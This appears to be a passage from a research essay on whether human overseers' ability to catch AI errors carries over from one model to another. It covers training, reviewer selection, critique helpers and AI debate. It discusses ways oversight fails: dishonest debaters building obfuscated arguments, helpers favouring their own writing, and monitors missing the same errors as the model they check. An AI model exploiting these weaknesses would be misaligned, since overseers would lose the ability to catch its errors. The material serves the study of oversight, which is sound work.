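Here r is the correlation between the old system's accuracy and the new one's, and it is 0 if the accuracy of one doesn't help predict the accuracy of the other. Suppose models of this kind are right 85% of the time on average, and the old one was right 95% of the time. If r is 0.35, the reviewer should expect the new model to be right 88.5% of the time. Carrying over 3 or 4 of every 10 points is therefore about right if r is between 0.3 and 0.4. In the experiment, the 90% task always came before one on which the AI was less accurate, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

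A reviewer who distrusted one model often has good reason to be somewhat suspicious of a similar one, because models from different developers share some errors. Her suspicion should fade as she gathers evidence about the new model. It is less justified when the two systems do different work or when her opinion of the old one rests on a single striking failure.

The same reasoning shows when a lower threshold is justified. In the example, the reviewer's threshold fell by about 0.61 standard deviations, the difference between the points on the normal curve that give false alarm rates of 10% and 25%. If her old threshold struck the right balance between missed errors and false alarms, the new one is right when the odds that a summary is faulty have risen by a factor of

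e^(d' × fall in threshold) = e^(1.5 × 0.61) ≈ 2.5

Extra suspicion of a new model would be useful if the old model got 5% of summaries wrong and the new one gets about 12% wrong. If the new model is no worse, the extra suspicion mostly wastes time.

Too much trust is harder to correct than too much suspicion. If the reviewer flags a sound summary, she can learn of her mistake when someone rechecks it, but a summary with an error she missed looks sound to her. Suppose the new model gets 12% of its summaries wrong, but she expects an excellent model and so catches only 40% of the errors. She will find errors in about 5% of the summaries and could go on believing that the other 95% are fine.

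## Can transferable skill be trained, or must it be selected for?

The hospital could try to train its reviewer to catch errors from models she hasn't worked with yet, or it could look for people who are already good at catching errors from any model.

Most of the research on training and selection tests whether people can tell AI-generated faces, photographs or texts from real ones. A few studies test whether people follow an automated adviser when it is wrong, which is much closer to oversight.

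### Finding out who was right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how often people accept an AI's errors. In their third experiment, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how often the chatbot talked students out of their correct answer to the fifth question.

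| Feedback | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned to discount a chatbot that was always wrong. For students who didn't, the chatbot's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Two earlier experiments ended with a question the students were unsure about, and on that question the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded 61% of students who got feedback and 89% of those who didn't.

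Students seem to have learned from feedback how much to trust the chatbot, but not how to tell its good arguments from its bad ones. In the first experiment, which gave everyone feedback, the chatbot's last piece of advice was right about half the time. Students accepted it in 76% of cases when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. In signal detection terms, they changed their threshold without gaining sensitivity. A reviewer who has learned only that one model is usually wrong has learned little that would help her oversee another.

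The students also couldn't say why the chatbot was wrong. Those with the always-wrong version rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at an average of 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9.

Feedback can improve sensitivity too, at least for telling AI text from human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers each read 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and said which was which. People who learned the answer after each pair got 65.1% right, compared with 55.4% for those who learned the answers only at the end. Because every pair contained one text of each kind, nobody could raise their score just by becoming more suspicious.

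The group with feedback improved as it went along, while the other group did not. Many people started with the wrong idea of what AI writing is like and tended to assume the more readable text was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of a right answer were about eight times higher when that assumption was true, compared with only about three times higher with feedback. People without feedback also made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

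But feedback doesn't help if people can't see what they should have noticed. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nightingale and Farid told participants after each of 128 faces whether they were right. The participants' accuracy did not improve over time. Those who had first seen examples of typical flaws did about 10% better than those who hadn't.

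Neither Jones and colleagues nor the Czech researchers tested whether what people learned from feedback helped them with a second model. Jones and colleagues switched to GPT-5 for their last experiment after GPT-4.5 became unavailable, but they recruited new participants.

### Glitches or general impressions

Courses on spotting AI images have mostly taught specific cues, such as a sixth finger or odd earrings. These cues quickly become outdated. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that a software update, or just a different prompt, can remove them.

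In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught something broader by drawing people's attention to six qualities of a face. AI faces tend to be better proportioned, more symmetrical and more attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. All 45 people in the main study improved on faces they had not trained on. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, so it must have started at around chance or below, since it can't exceed 100%. A control study in which people took the test twice showed that practice did not explain the gain, and an online replication also found an improvement.

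The AI faces came from StyleGAN, a family of GANs. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the team still needs to find out whether the training works for other AI faces. It might, because any generator that learns from millions of photographs may drift towards the average face, whatever its design. But Gray, Davis and colleagues note in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) that researchers think this averageness comes from how GANs produce faces. Diffusion models work differently, so their faces may not share it, and a fraudster could also ask one for a lopsided, memorable face.

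A second course, which takes 15 to 20 minutes, also relies mainly on general impressions. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes its three parts. People first learn that some of their instincts are backwards, because a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face is more likely to be AI-generated. They then learn about useful signs they tend to overlook, such as a very polished image, and finally about signs to ignore, such as smooth skin.

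*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on this course with 661 people. Without training, participants did worse than chance. After training, they did better than chance, and still did 20 days later. They caught more AI faces and wrongly flagged fewer real ones, so the course improved their sensitivity. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN2, so these experiments didn't test a new generator either.

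The idea for the course came from an earlier result, according to the University of Southampton's outline of the project. Miller and colleagues had asked people which features they used to judge whether faces were real or AI-generated. A computer program that used those features classified 94% of the faces correctly, but the people could not tell the two apart because they misinterpreted the features they had noticed.

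Overseers may have the same problem. The hospital's reviewer may already notice when a summary reads unusually smoothly, but count that in its favour. If the model writes smoothly when it is covering gaps in the record, she only needs to learn to treat smoothness as a warning sign. That lesson would help with any other model that writes smoothly when it lacks information, but it would mislead her about a model that always writes smoothly.

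### The intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested training that again focused on visible flaws but covered a wide range of them. Thirty-two US intelligence analysts judged 40 images, listened to a half-hour talk, and then judged 40 more. The talk used 50 AI images and seven real ones to illustrate five kinds of flaw: odd anatomy, artificial textures, objects that couldn't work, impossible light or perspective, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense.

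Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts made fewer mistakes about real photographs. Their published estimates imply a smaller gain, mostly on the AI images. Half of the analysts saw one set of images before the talk and another after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order, so accuracy on each set can be compared before and after the talk.

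| Image set | Accuracy before the talk | Accuracy after the talk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 78% |
| B | 68% | 73% |

The gains are 6 and 5 points. The 9-point figure is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Analysts who went from set B to set A improved by 10 points, and those who went from A to B improved by 1. The difference arises because set A was easier, and it would exist even if the talk had taught nothing. The same method gives a gain of about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones, the reverse of what the paper concludes.

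The talk does seem to have worked. In a separate analysis that avoids the problem by averaging over the two orders, d' rose by 0.36. However, every analyst heard the talk, so some of the gain could come from having already judged 40 images. The images in the talk and the test also came from the same three generators (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion), so the study didn't test how the analysts would do with a fourth.

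### A test on a second generator

Chen, Seo and colleagues trained 237 people with faces from StyleGAN3, then tested them on faces from both StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN2, a generator that the training had left out. Some people learned about three kinds of glitch, some saw AI faces alongside real faces of the same sex or race, and some did both. The figures below combine all three groups. The catch rates and d' are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

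| Faces | Flagged before training | Flagged after one session | d' before | d' after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 (in the training) | 68% | 84% | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| StyleGAN2 (not in the training) | 36% | 59% | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Real | 36% | 41% | – | – |

People improved just as much on StyleGAN2 faces as on StyleGAN3 faces. Their d' rose by 0.45 on StyleGAN2 and 0.40 on StyleGAN3, which would make the transfer ratio about 1.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that the skill had not carried over properly, because people still caught far fewer StyleGAN2 faces, but those faces were harder from the start.

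That is the most encouraging figure in the research on training, but it probably overstates the course's effect. The study had no untrained group, so an unknown part of both gains may come from taking the test twice. The two generators are also closely related and were trained on the same collection of photographs, so this was near transfer. People may have carried over a habit more than a cue, since the StyleGAN2 faces had no obvious glitches. When the researchers asked people what they had learned, about one in seven said they now paid more attention to detail in general.

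A second session didn't help. In the group that learned only about glitches, accuracy on real faces fell further, from 59% to 54%. Chen and colleagues think this group became too ready to call a face fake because it had seen no real faces during training. Studying only threats had a similar effect on people searching luggage, so a course for overseers should include plenty of correct output.

None of these experiments taught specific cues to one group and broader qualities to another, then tested both groups on a new generator. The case for teaching broader qualities therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how generators work. That reasoning is good and fits the result of the air-gun experiment. A reviewer who knows that one model invents functions in a particular library has one place to look. If she also knows that models invent things where they have seen few examples, she has some idea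 where to look in any new model's work, though she still has to work out which subjects are rare.

However, principles probably can't replace examples. Kamali and colleagues report that, in a study by Bray and colleagues, a written checklist of visual cues without pictures or feedback did not significantly improve people's ability to spot AI images.

### Examples and comparisons

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short courses on AI images in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The courses used written tips, pictures of typical flaws, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes such images. The best improved people's ability to tell real images from fakes by 13 percentage points, without making them trust real images less. According to a more detailed account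 of the results by Kamali and colleagues, pointing out typical flaws worked best.

Training on varied examples should help skill transfer, and the best evidence for this still comes from the luggage experiments. Kamali and colleagues suggest that variety also explains why their analysts became better at recognising real photographs. Their talk used ten times as many AI images as the picture-based course by Geissler and colleagues, and the images came from three generators instead of one. But most of the improvement disappears when the gain is calculated correctly, so there is little improvement for variety to explain.

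Comparing cases has less support here than in the research on analogies. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* describes an earlier study of three kinds of brief instruction on spotting AI writing. One group read about useful and misleading cues, another saw examples with explanations, and a third compared a human text with an AI one. All three groups improved, but only the examples had a significant effect. The Southampton course mixes real and AI faces and asks people to guess before showing the answer, but also tells them what to look for, so its success can't show how much the comparisons contributed.

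### Warnings and planted failures

A warning is easy to give and could apply to every model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings make people less likely to accept an AI's errors. People looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, with help from a supposed AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

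After 60 cases with the AI, people judged 25 more on their own. Their decisions showed the AI's bias, though less so among those who had read a warning. Overseers should worry about this kind of negative transfer. A reviewer who has spent a year approving summaries that play down side effects may come to think summaries should read that way, and then approve the same fault in the next model's summaries.

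A warning gives people a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't help them recognise those errors. In an earlier version of this task, people could classify the tissue well without help, and the AI's mistakes were easy to see. The hospital's reviewer would gain much less from a warning about errors that take a doctor's knowledge to spot.

Letting people experience failures may work better than describing them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not guarantee that they would reject a wrong diagnosis. This is one of the more relevant experiments for oversight because it measured both how much people checked and whether they accepted errors. It did not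 test whether people kept checking when they moved to a different aid.

### A course that barely worked

Gains from training in an experiment can shrink when the training becomes part of a job. A sobering example is a 2025 field trial by Ho and colleagues of training against phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or get people to click on harmful links. Employees had to spot the occasional bad email among many ordinary ones, a task similar to recognizing AI writing or detecting AI errors, though the trial measured neither.

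Over eight months, the researchers sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. Most employees who fell for one saw training material right away, while a control group did not. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. People who had recently taken the organisation's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

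In this training, people learned of their mistake as soon as they made it, which had worked so well for Jones and colleagues. But most of them spent very little time on the material. Those who completed an interactive version did better later, but they had chosen to complete it and may have been more careful to begin with.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for the least successful email, and about 30% fell for the most successful. If overseeing AI is similar, switching to a more convincing model could easily cause a hospital's staff to miss more additional errors than a course of this kind would help them catch.

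### What a correlation can and can't show

If training does so little, it may be better to choose people who are already good at the job. Suppose the hospital tests its reviewers on two models and finds that those who catch the most errors from model A also catch the most from model B. Some reviewers may read more carefully than others, whichever model they check, so this result wouldn't show that practice on A helps with B.

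In an invented example, one reviewer catches 80% of model A's errors and 70% of model B's, and another catches 60% and 50%. A course on model A then raises both reviewers' catch rates on A by 10 points and leaves their rates on B unchanged. The first reviewer is still better on both models, so the correlation stays the same, but the transfer ratio is zero. Conversely, a course could help everyone equally on both models even if skill on one were unrelated to skill on the other.

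A correlation is enough to make selection worthwhile, though. If scores on both models follow bell curves, then

expected advantage on model B = r × advantage on model A

where r is the correlation and both advantages are in standard deviations above the average applicant. The best fifth of applicants on model A would score about 1.4 standard deviations above average on it. If r were 0.5, they would be about 0.7 above average on model B without any training. If r were 0.1, they would be only 0.14 above average, and the hospital might as well have picked names from a hat.

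### People who never forget a face

The best evidence on selection concerns super-recognisers, people exceptionally good at recognising faces. Gray and colleagues recruited people who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests of face memory or matching, to see whether this ability would help with a different task, telling faces generated by StyleGAN3 from real ones. Some super-recognisers and some ordinary people first had about five minutes of training, which pointed out glitches in a few AI faces and gave feedback on ten practice faces. The table shows the average d' of each group.

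| Group | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 |

A negative d' means that people called real faces fake more often than they called AI faces fake. Among untrained people, super-recognisers had a d' about 0.5 higher than ordinary people. Training raised ordinary people's d' by about 0.4, roughly to the level of untrained super-recognisers. Trained super-recognisers did best by a wide margin, but still caught only 64% of the AI faces.

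Training seemed to help super-recognisers more, but the difference in gains could be due to chance. Gray and colleagues think super-recognisers use signs other than glitches, which would explain why learning about glitches still helped them. The researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the estimated effect of training is less certain than it looks.

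Gray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which super-recognisers also did better than ordinary people with faces from another generator, StyleGAN2. But another study found that they had no advantage with deepfake videos, so even this talent may not transfer widely. There is also no reason to think a talent for judging faces would help anyone find a missing allergy.

Selection looks much less promising for lies, which are closer to what a deceptive model might produce, because Bond and DePaulo found few people who could detect them well.

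### Solo ability, experience and enthusiasm

In 2025 Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who had answered questions both alone and with an AI, and found that the ability to work with an AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at seeing things from another's point of view did better with the AI, but not on their own. An employer who selects overseers for their knowledge or their ability to solve problems alone might therefore miss the best ones.

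The two researchers measured how well people and AI did together, not how many AI errors people caught or whether they could recognise AI writing. If the AI was usually right, someone could score very well by asking clear questions and believing every answer. So the result is a good reason not to choose overseers by their solo scores alone, but it doesn't identify who would notice when the AI is wrong.

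Years of experience also did not reliably predict who benefited from AI help in a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Neither did subspecialty or familiarity with AI tools. Some radiologists became more accurate with the help and others became less accurate, and the weaker ones did not consistently gain more than the stronger ones. Wrong predictions from the AI made the radiologists less accurate overall. The study measured the accuracy of diagnoses made with AI help, which depends on using the AI's correct predictions as well as catching its errors.

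Studies of authorship suggest the same. Before training, the intelligence analysts did about as well as members of the public had done on a larger set of similar images. In the Czech experiment, how often people said they used AI did not predict how well they recognised its writing. The frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues recognised AI writing without training, but the researchers had picked most of them for that ability.

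Personality may matter more than experience, but it is easy to select for the wrong thing. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on "need for cognition" (roughly, how much they enjoy thinking hard) were the best at resisting persuasion. Resisting persuasion helps only when the AI is wrong. A hospital that hired for this trait might get reviewers who doubt the AI more readily but are no better than anyone else at telling when it is wrong.

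Testing candidates on the work itself is probably the safest way to choose, preferably with output from at least two models to show whether their skill transfers. But the test would have to be fairly long. With only 20 errors from each model, a reviewer who really catches 70% of them could easily score anywhere between 50% and 90%, and the hospital would often hire a weaker candidate who happened to score higher.

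## Does help from AI make an overseer's skill more general?

The hospital could give its reviewer an AI helper that lists possible faults in each summary. She would then decide which criticisms are true, and that task would change little if the hospital changed the model or moved her back to reviewing code. If practice carries over through identical elements, it should carry over well between tasks this similar.

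Researchers usually defend AI help on the simpler grounds that people catch more errors with it. That can be true even if this shared-format argument is false. If a helper raised everyone's catch rate by 10 points on every model, both novices and veterans would benefit, but the veterans' experience wouldn't transfer any better to a new system. To support the argument, an experiment would have to show that practice on one system helps people oversee another more when they work with a helper than when they work alone.

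None of the experiments below did this. The critique and debate experiments measured whether people found errors or chose right answers, not whether they recognised AI writing.

### What a list of criticisms leaves to the reviewer

Suppose the helper writes that a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy recorded in 2019. The reviewer has to understand the criticism, find the entry in the chart and decide whether the omission matters. She also has to consider what problems the helper didn't mention, which is easy to forget when she has a tidy list of criticisms.

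Critique looks most promising for omissions like this one, because an omission leaves nothing on the page for her to notice. The criticism says what is missing, and she can look up that claim just as she would look up an invented diagnosis. She can therefore use the same search for two types of error that used to require different ones.

Errors that the helper doesn't mention still require her old skills. Her overall catch rate is

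catch rate = h × a + (1 − h) × u

where h is the share of errors the helper points out, a is the share of those correct criticisms she accepts, and u is the share of the remaining errors she finds herself. Suppose the helper points out 80% of the old model's errors, she accepts 90% of the correct criticisms, and she finds 30% of the rest. She catches 78% of all errors. If the helper points out only 50% of a new model's errors, her catch rate falls to 60%, even though her skill at judging criticisms has transferred perfectly. If she had stopped looking beyond the list, it would fall from 72% to 45%.

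The helper is also an AI system, and she has to learn its habits too. The shared format should therefore help most when the hospital changes the model but keeps the helper. If it replaces both at once, the page may look familiar even though the criticisms deserve much more or less trust than before.

### What a debate leaves to the judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having AI models debate each other to help a judge who knows less than the models do. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending one, so the honest side tends to win.

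In the hospital, one model might argue that a summary is safe to file and the other that it isn't, because it omits the allergy. The first replies that a later test ruled the allergy out. The reviewer no longer has to find the omission herself, but she has to check that the test is in the chart and decide whether it settles the matter. She also has to notice if one model never answers the other's best point.

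Some of this should carry over to other subjects. An unanswered point looks much the same in a dispute about a contract as in one about a patient. But knowing whether a particular test rules out an allergy takes medical knowledge, and she can get that from a debate only if she can tell which debater to believe.

Debate may also make the reviewer's general level of suspicion matter less. If two models defend rival diagnoses, she has to choose one, and distrusting AI doesn't help her decide which.

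### The early experiments

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries. According to Recchia and colleagues, people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than they found unassisted. The tasks were fairly simple compared with work that needs an expert.

McAleese and colleagues (2024) did similar work on computer code at OpenAI. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. The model also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, although most of that data wasn't code. This suggests that the model's skill at finding errors transferred between subjects, but not that the skill of the people using it did.

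The first large experiments on debate used questions about stories that the judge could not read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people who knew the story argue for opposing answers. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help, while language model judges scored 76% and 48%.

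Khan and colleagues also found that the same judge became more accurate as the debaters became more capable, as did Kenton and colleagues in 2024. This is encouraging for an overseer whose employer upgrades its model. Wen and colleagues found that a model became harder to check after it was trained on people's approval, but in a debate the opponent improves too and can point out what the judge would have missed.

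I would not rely on this much for the hospital. The judges of the stories could have understood the text but didn't have it, so an accurate quotation could settle a question. The hospital's reviewer has the whole chart but lacks the medical training, and a quotation from the chart won't make up for that.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of practice. The Michael and Khan teams both drew their stories from the same collection, so their results can't show whether a judge who had practised on fiction would do well on medicine. Kenton and colleagues did vary the subject, with tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate generally beat consultancy, but they used language models as judges.

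In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had opinions. People were about 10 percentage points more accurate after an AI debate than after hearing from one AI adviser, and those with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did. The experiment compared two formats, so it doesn't show whether judging one set of claims prepared anyone for another. It does suggest that judges' existing beliefs matter as well as their skill at following arguments, and that the influence of those beliefs can differ from one subject to the next.

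### A way to measure transfer

*FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues' collection of expert-marked errors, could fill much of this gap. It contains both correct and flawed answers, and the researchers measured how well people with relevant expertise did on several of its datasets. The table restates their results as catch rates and false alarm rates.

| Material | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flaws correctly explained |
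|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 7% | 60% |
| Legal arguments | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Arguments about surgery | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar | 87% | 1% | 87% |

The researchers deliberately made the medical exam set hard by choosing questions so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong according to the answer key. The doctors could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The surgery figures come from a majority vote of three clinicians and cover only 39 flawed sentences.

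The last column would matter a great deal in a study of transfer, because someone who catches a flaw for the wrong reason may not catch the same kind of flaw in another system's work. On legal arguments, the expert caught 82% of the flawed sentences but gave the same reason as the reference experts for only 59%, though some of that gap may come from differences in wording or emphasis.

To test the shared-format argument, a researcher could have one group practise on the surgical arguments with AI criticisms beside them, and a second group practise without the criticisms. Two more groups would not practise, and only one of them would see criticisms during the test. Everyone would then judge new surgical and legal arguments in their group's format. If the shared-format argument is right, the transfer ratio from surgery to law, calculated from d', should be higher for people who had the criticisms.

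Researchers could use the same material to test whether skill transfers between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote arguments for both answers to the same questions in surgery, law and Lojban. People could practise judging GPT-3.5's arguments on half of the questions, then be tested on GPT-4's arguments on the other half. Both models are old and come from OpenAI, so success would show only near transfer.

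The collection has some weaknesses for this purpose. It has only ten legal questions, and many of the flaws in the mathematics, science and code are ones that a model inserted on request. People might learn to spot the signs of a planted error and then do badly with mistakes that models make by accident.

The medical data also include a small natural experiment. One doctor judged all 319 answers, and agreed with the answer key on 46% of the first 149 and 58% of the last 170. Between the two batches, the researchers told the doctors that the model did poorly on such questions, and this doctor became less likely to agree with the model. The improvement may therefore be due to the warning rather than to learning. The other doctors judged smaller shares of the same questions, and their agreement with the key stayed at 54%.

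### A helper that misses the same errors

A helper adds least when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, and work by Goel and colleagues suggests that this overlap grows as models improve. The reviewer can't see the overlap, because a short list of criticisms may mean either that the summary is good or that the helper missed the same errors as the model that wrote it.

Helpers can also detect that a solution is wrong without identifying the error. On the hard science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as the best models at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at locating the error. A reviewer who saw only its verdicts might think it an excellent helper, even though its explanations could send her to the wrong line.

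A few words in a helper's instructions can change how readily it criticises. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using experts' judgments as the standard. Under ordinary instructions, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and rejected none of the sound ones. Under harsher instructions, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected 25.6% of the sound ones.

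An overseer would have a different job under each set of instructions. Suppose one proposal in ten is unsound. With the ordinary instructions, the helper flags only unsound proposals, so she could learn to accept its flags. With the harsher instructions, only about one flag in five is right. Someone at the hospital could make this change in an afternoon without telling her, and her habit of agreeing with the helper would then make her wrong about roughly four in five of the proposals it flags.

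### A helper that prefers its own writing

An AI helper may also rate a text more highly if it wrote it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can recognise their own output, not whether they can find errors. The researchers trained three small open-weight models to recognise their own writing, then had them rank answers to 805 instructions.

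After the training that most resembled the ranking task, one model moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places and another by 0.45. The third mostly moved its own answers down. The researchers then trained the first model to label a rival's writing as its own, and it moved the rival's answers up by 1.14 places. This suggests that the models favoured whatever they identified as their own, not just a style they had learned to recognise.

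The size of the problem in ordinary use is less clear. Models tend to claim authorship of text they consider good, so a model that prefers its own answers may sometimes be judging quality fairly. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't check whether the rankings became less accurate. If the bias is real, it would make a helper most lenient when it checks another copy of itself. After using the helper on a different model's summaries, the reviewer would then expect more criticism than she gets.

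### A helper that convinces people of the wrong thing

People can judge a debate well only if the side that is right usually has the better argument. Recchia and colleagues describe how this could fail. A model may recognise a pattern without being able to explain it, as when it predicts the next word of a document from thousands of weak statistical cues. If developers reward debaters for winning, the model may win more often by arguing for an answer that is easier to defend.

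The same could happen when a model assesses a patient. It might correctly detect from many small signs that the patient is getting worse, but have no single fact to point to. Its opponent in a debate could cite a normal temperature and a good night's sleep. An experienced debate judge might be especially easy to mislead, having learned to favour the side with specific evidence.

On difficult subjects, a dishonest debater can also build a long argument with a flaw that the honest side can't locate, even when the honest side knows the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The reviewer would see one side offer detailed reasoning and the other fail to answer it. Noticing unanswered points was the part of her skill that seemed most likely to carry over, and here it would lead her to favor the wrong side.

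Even a helper with the right verdict can give bad reasons for it. In the programming data, expert programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments in which GPT-4 correctly said whether a program worked. These problems were also hard to identify. One programmer's account of what was wrong matched the reference account for only 26% of the faulty arguments with right verdicts, compared with 60% of the arguments with wrong verdicts. Some of the arguments with right verdicts may have had several faults, though, so the two accounts could have described different ones.

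This matters more for transfer than for the immediate task. Suppose the helper tells the reviewer to reject a summary because of a wrong date, when the real fault is a missing allergy. She is right to reject the summary, and the hospital records that she caught a bad one, but she has also learned to look for wrong dates. Feedback only on whether her verdicts were right would strengthen that mistaken lesson. Without any feedback, she might never learn how far to trust the helper, as happened to the students who argued with a chatbot.

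### When newer models are no better as judges

The shared-format argument would be stronger if helpers reliably became better judges as models improved. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this by asking whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. It measures agreement with experts' preferences, so a model can score badly without having missed a factual error.

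Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others agreed at rates too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

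Even the 60% could be luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about 5 points of 50%, and the best of 19 guessing models would be expected to score nearly 60%. But Fable 5 showed some signs of real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on each pair, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models in the test, was among those that did not clearly beat guessing, so general ability does not seem to guarantee this kind of judgment. But the test is too small to rule out slow improvement, because a difference of a few points between two models could easily be luck.

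Some of the models' mistakes look like people's failures of transfer. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected most directly. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

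The human standard also has problems. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among judgments they felt strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%, and those samples were small. Researchers had about six minutes to judge each proposal and four more to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

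Models do better when there is a definite flaw to find. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published papers and spoiled each method with a small change. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on *TASTE*, picked the sound version 77.9% of the time. Human checks suggested that only about 86% of the items were valid, so even a perfect judge might not have scored 100%. The models tended to fall for flawed designs that looked more specific or conventional, qualities that could easily reassure a human reader too.

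The gap between Opus 5's two results suggests that a helper's accuracy on one kind of question is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The hospital's reviewer might learn over several months that the helper's criticisms of doses are nearly always right. If she then used it to judge whether a discharge plan was sensible, its criticisms would have the same format and confident tone, but they might be little better than guesses.

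## How should oversight be designed and staffed if transfer is limited?

The hospital can't assume that a reviewer who is good with one model will be good with the next, or that an AI helper will compensate if she isn't. It has to decide which systems and subjects each reviewer covers, how much to retrain her after a change, and how to check whether the retraining worked. Aviation has dealt with similar problems for decades, as airlines move pilots between aircraft and airports test baggage screeners with planted threats. Neither practice involves AI output, so the evidence from them doesn't show how well people recognise AI writing or find AI errors.

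### Specialists, generalists and mixed teams

A hospital's reviewers can specialize in one AI system or in one subject. If a reviewer checks a single model's work in every department, much of what she knows becomes outdated at each upgrade. A doctor who checks medical summaries from any model keeps her medical knowledge and has to relearn only the model's habits. Medical training takes years, whereas a course on a model's errors might take a week. So a hospital that can't keep both the subject and the model constant should usually keep reviewers in their subject and let the models change.

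Specialists are hard to replace when they are ill or on leave, and they may have nothing to do while a colleague has a backlog. They can also get used to one model's faults, much as people in the experiments by Vicente and Matute kept making an AI's mistakes after they stopped using it.

Generalists rotate between systems, so the hospital can send them wherever they are needed. The luggage experiments suggest that varied practice may also prepare them better for unfamiliar errors. But they need retraining whenever one of their systems changes, and they see fewer outputs from each system.

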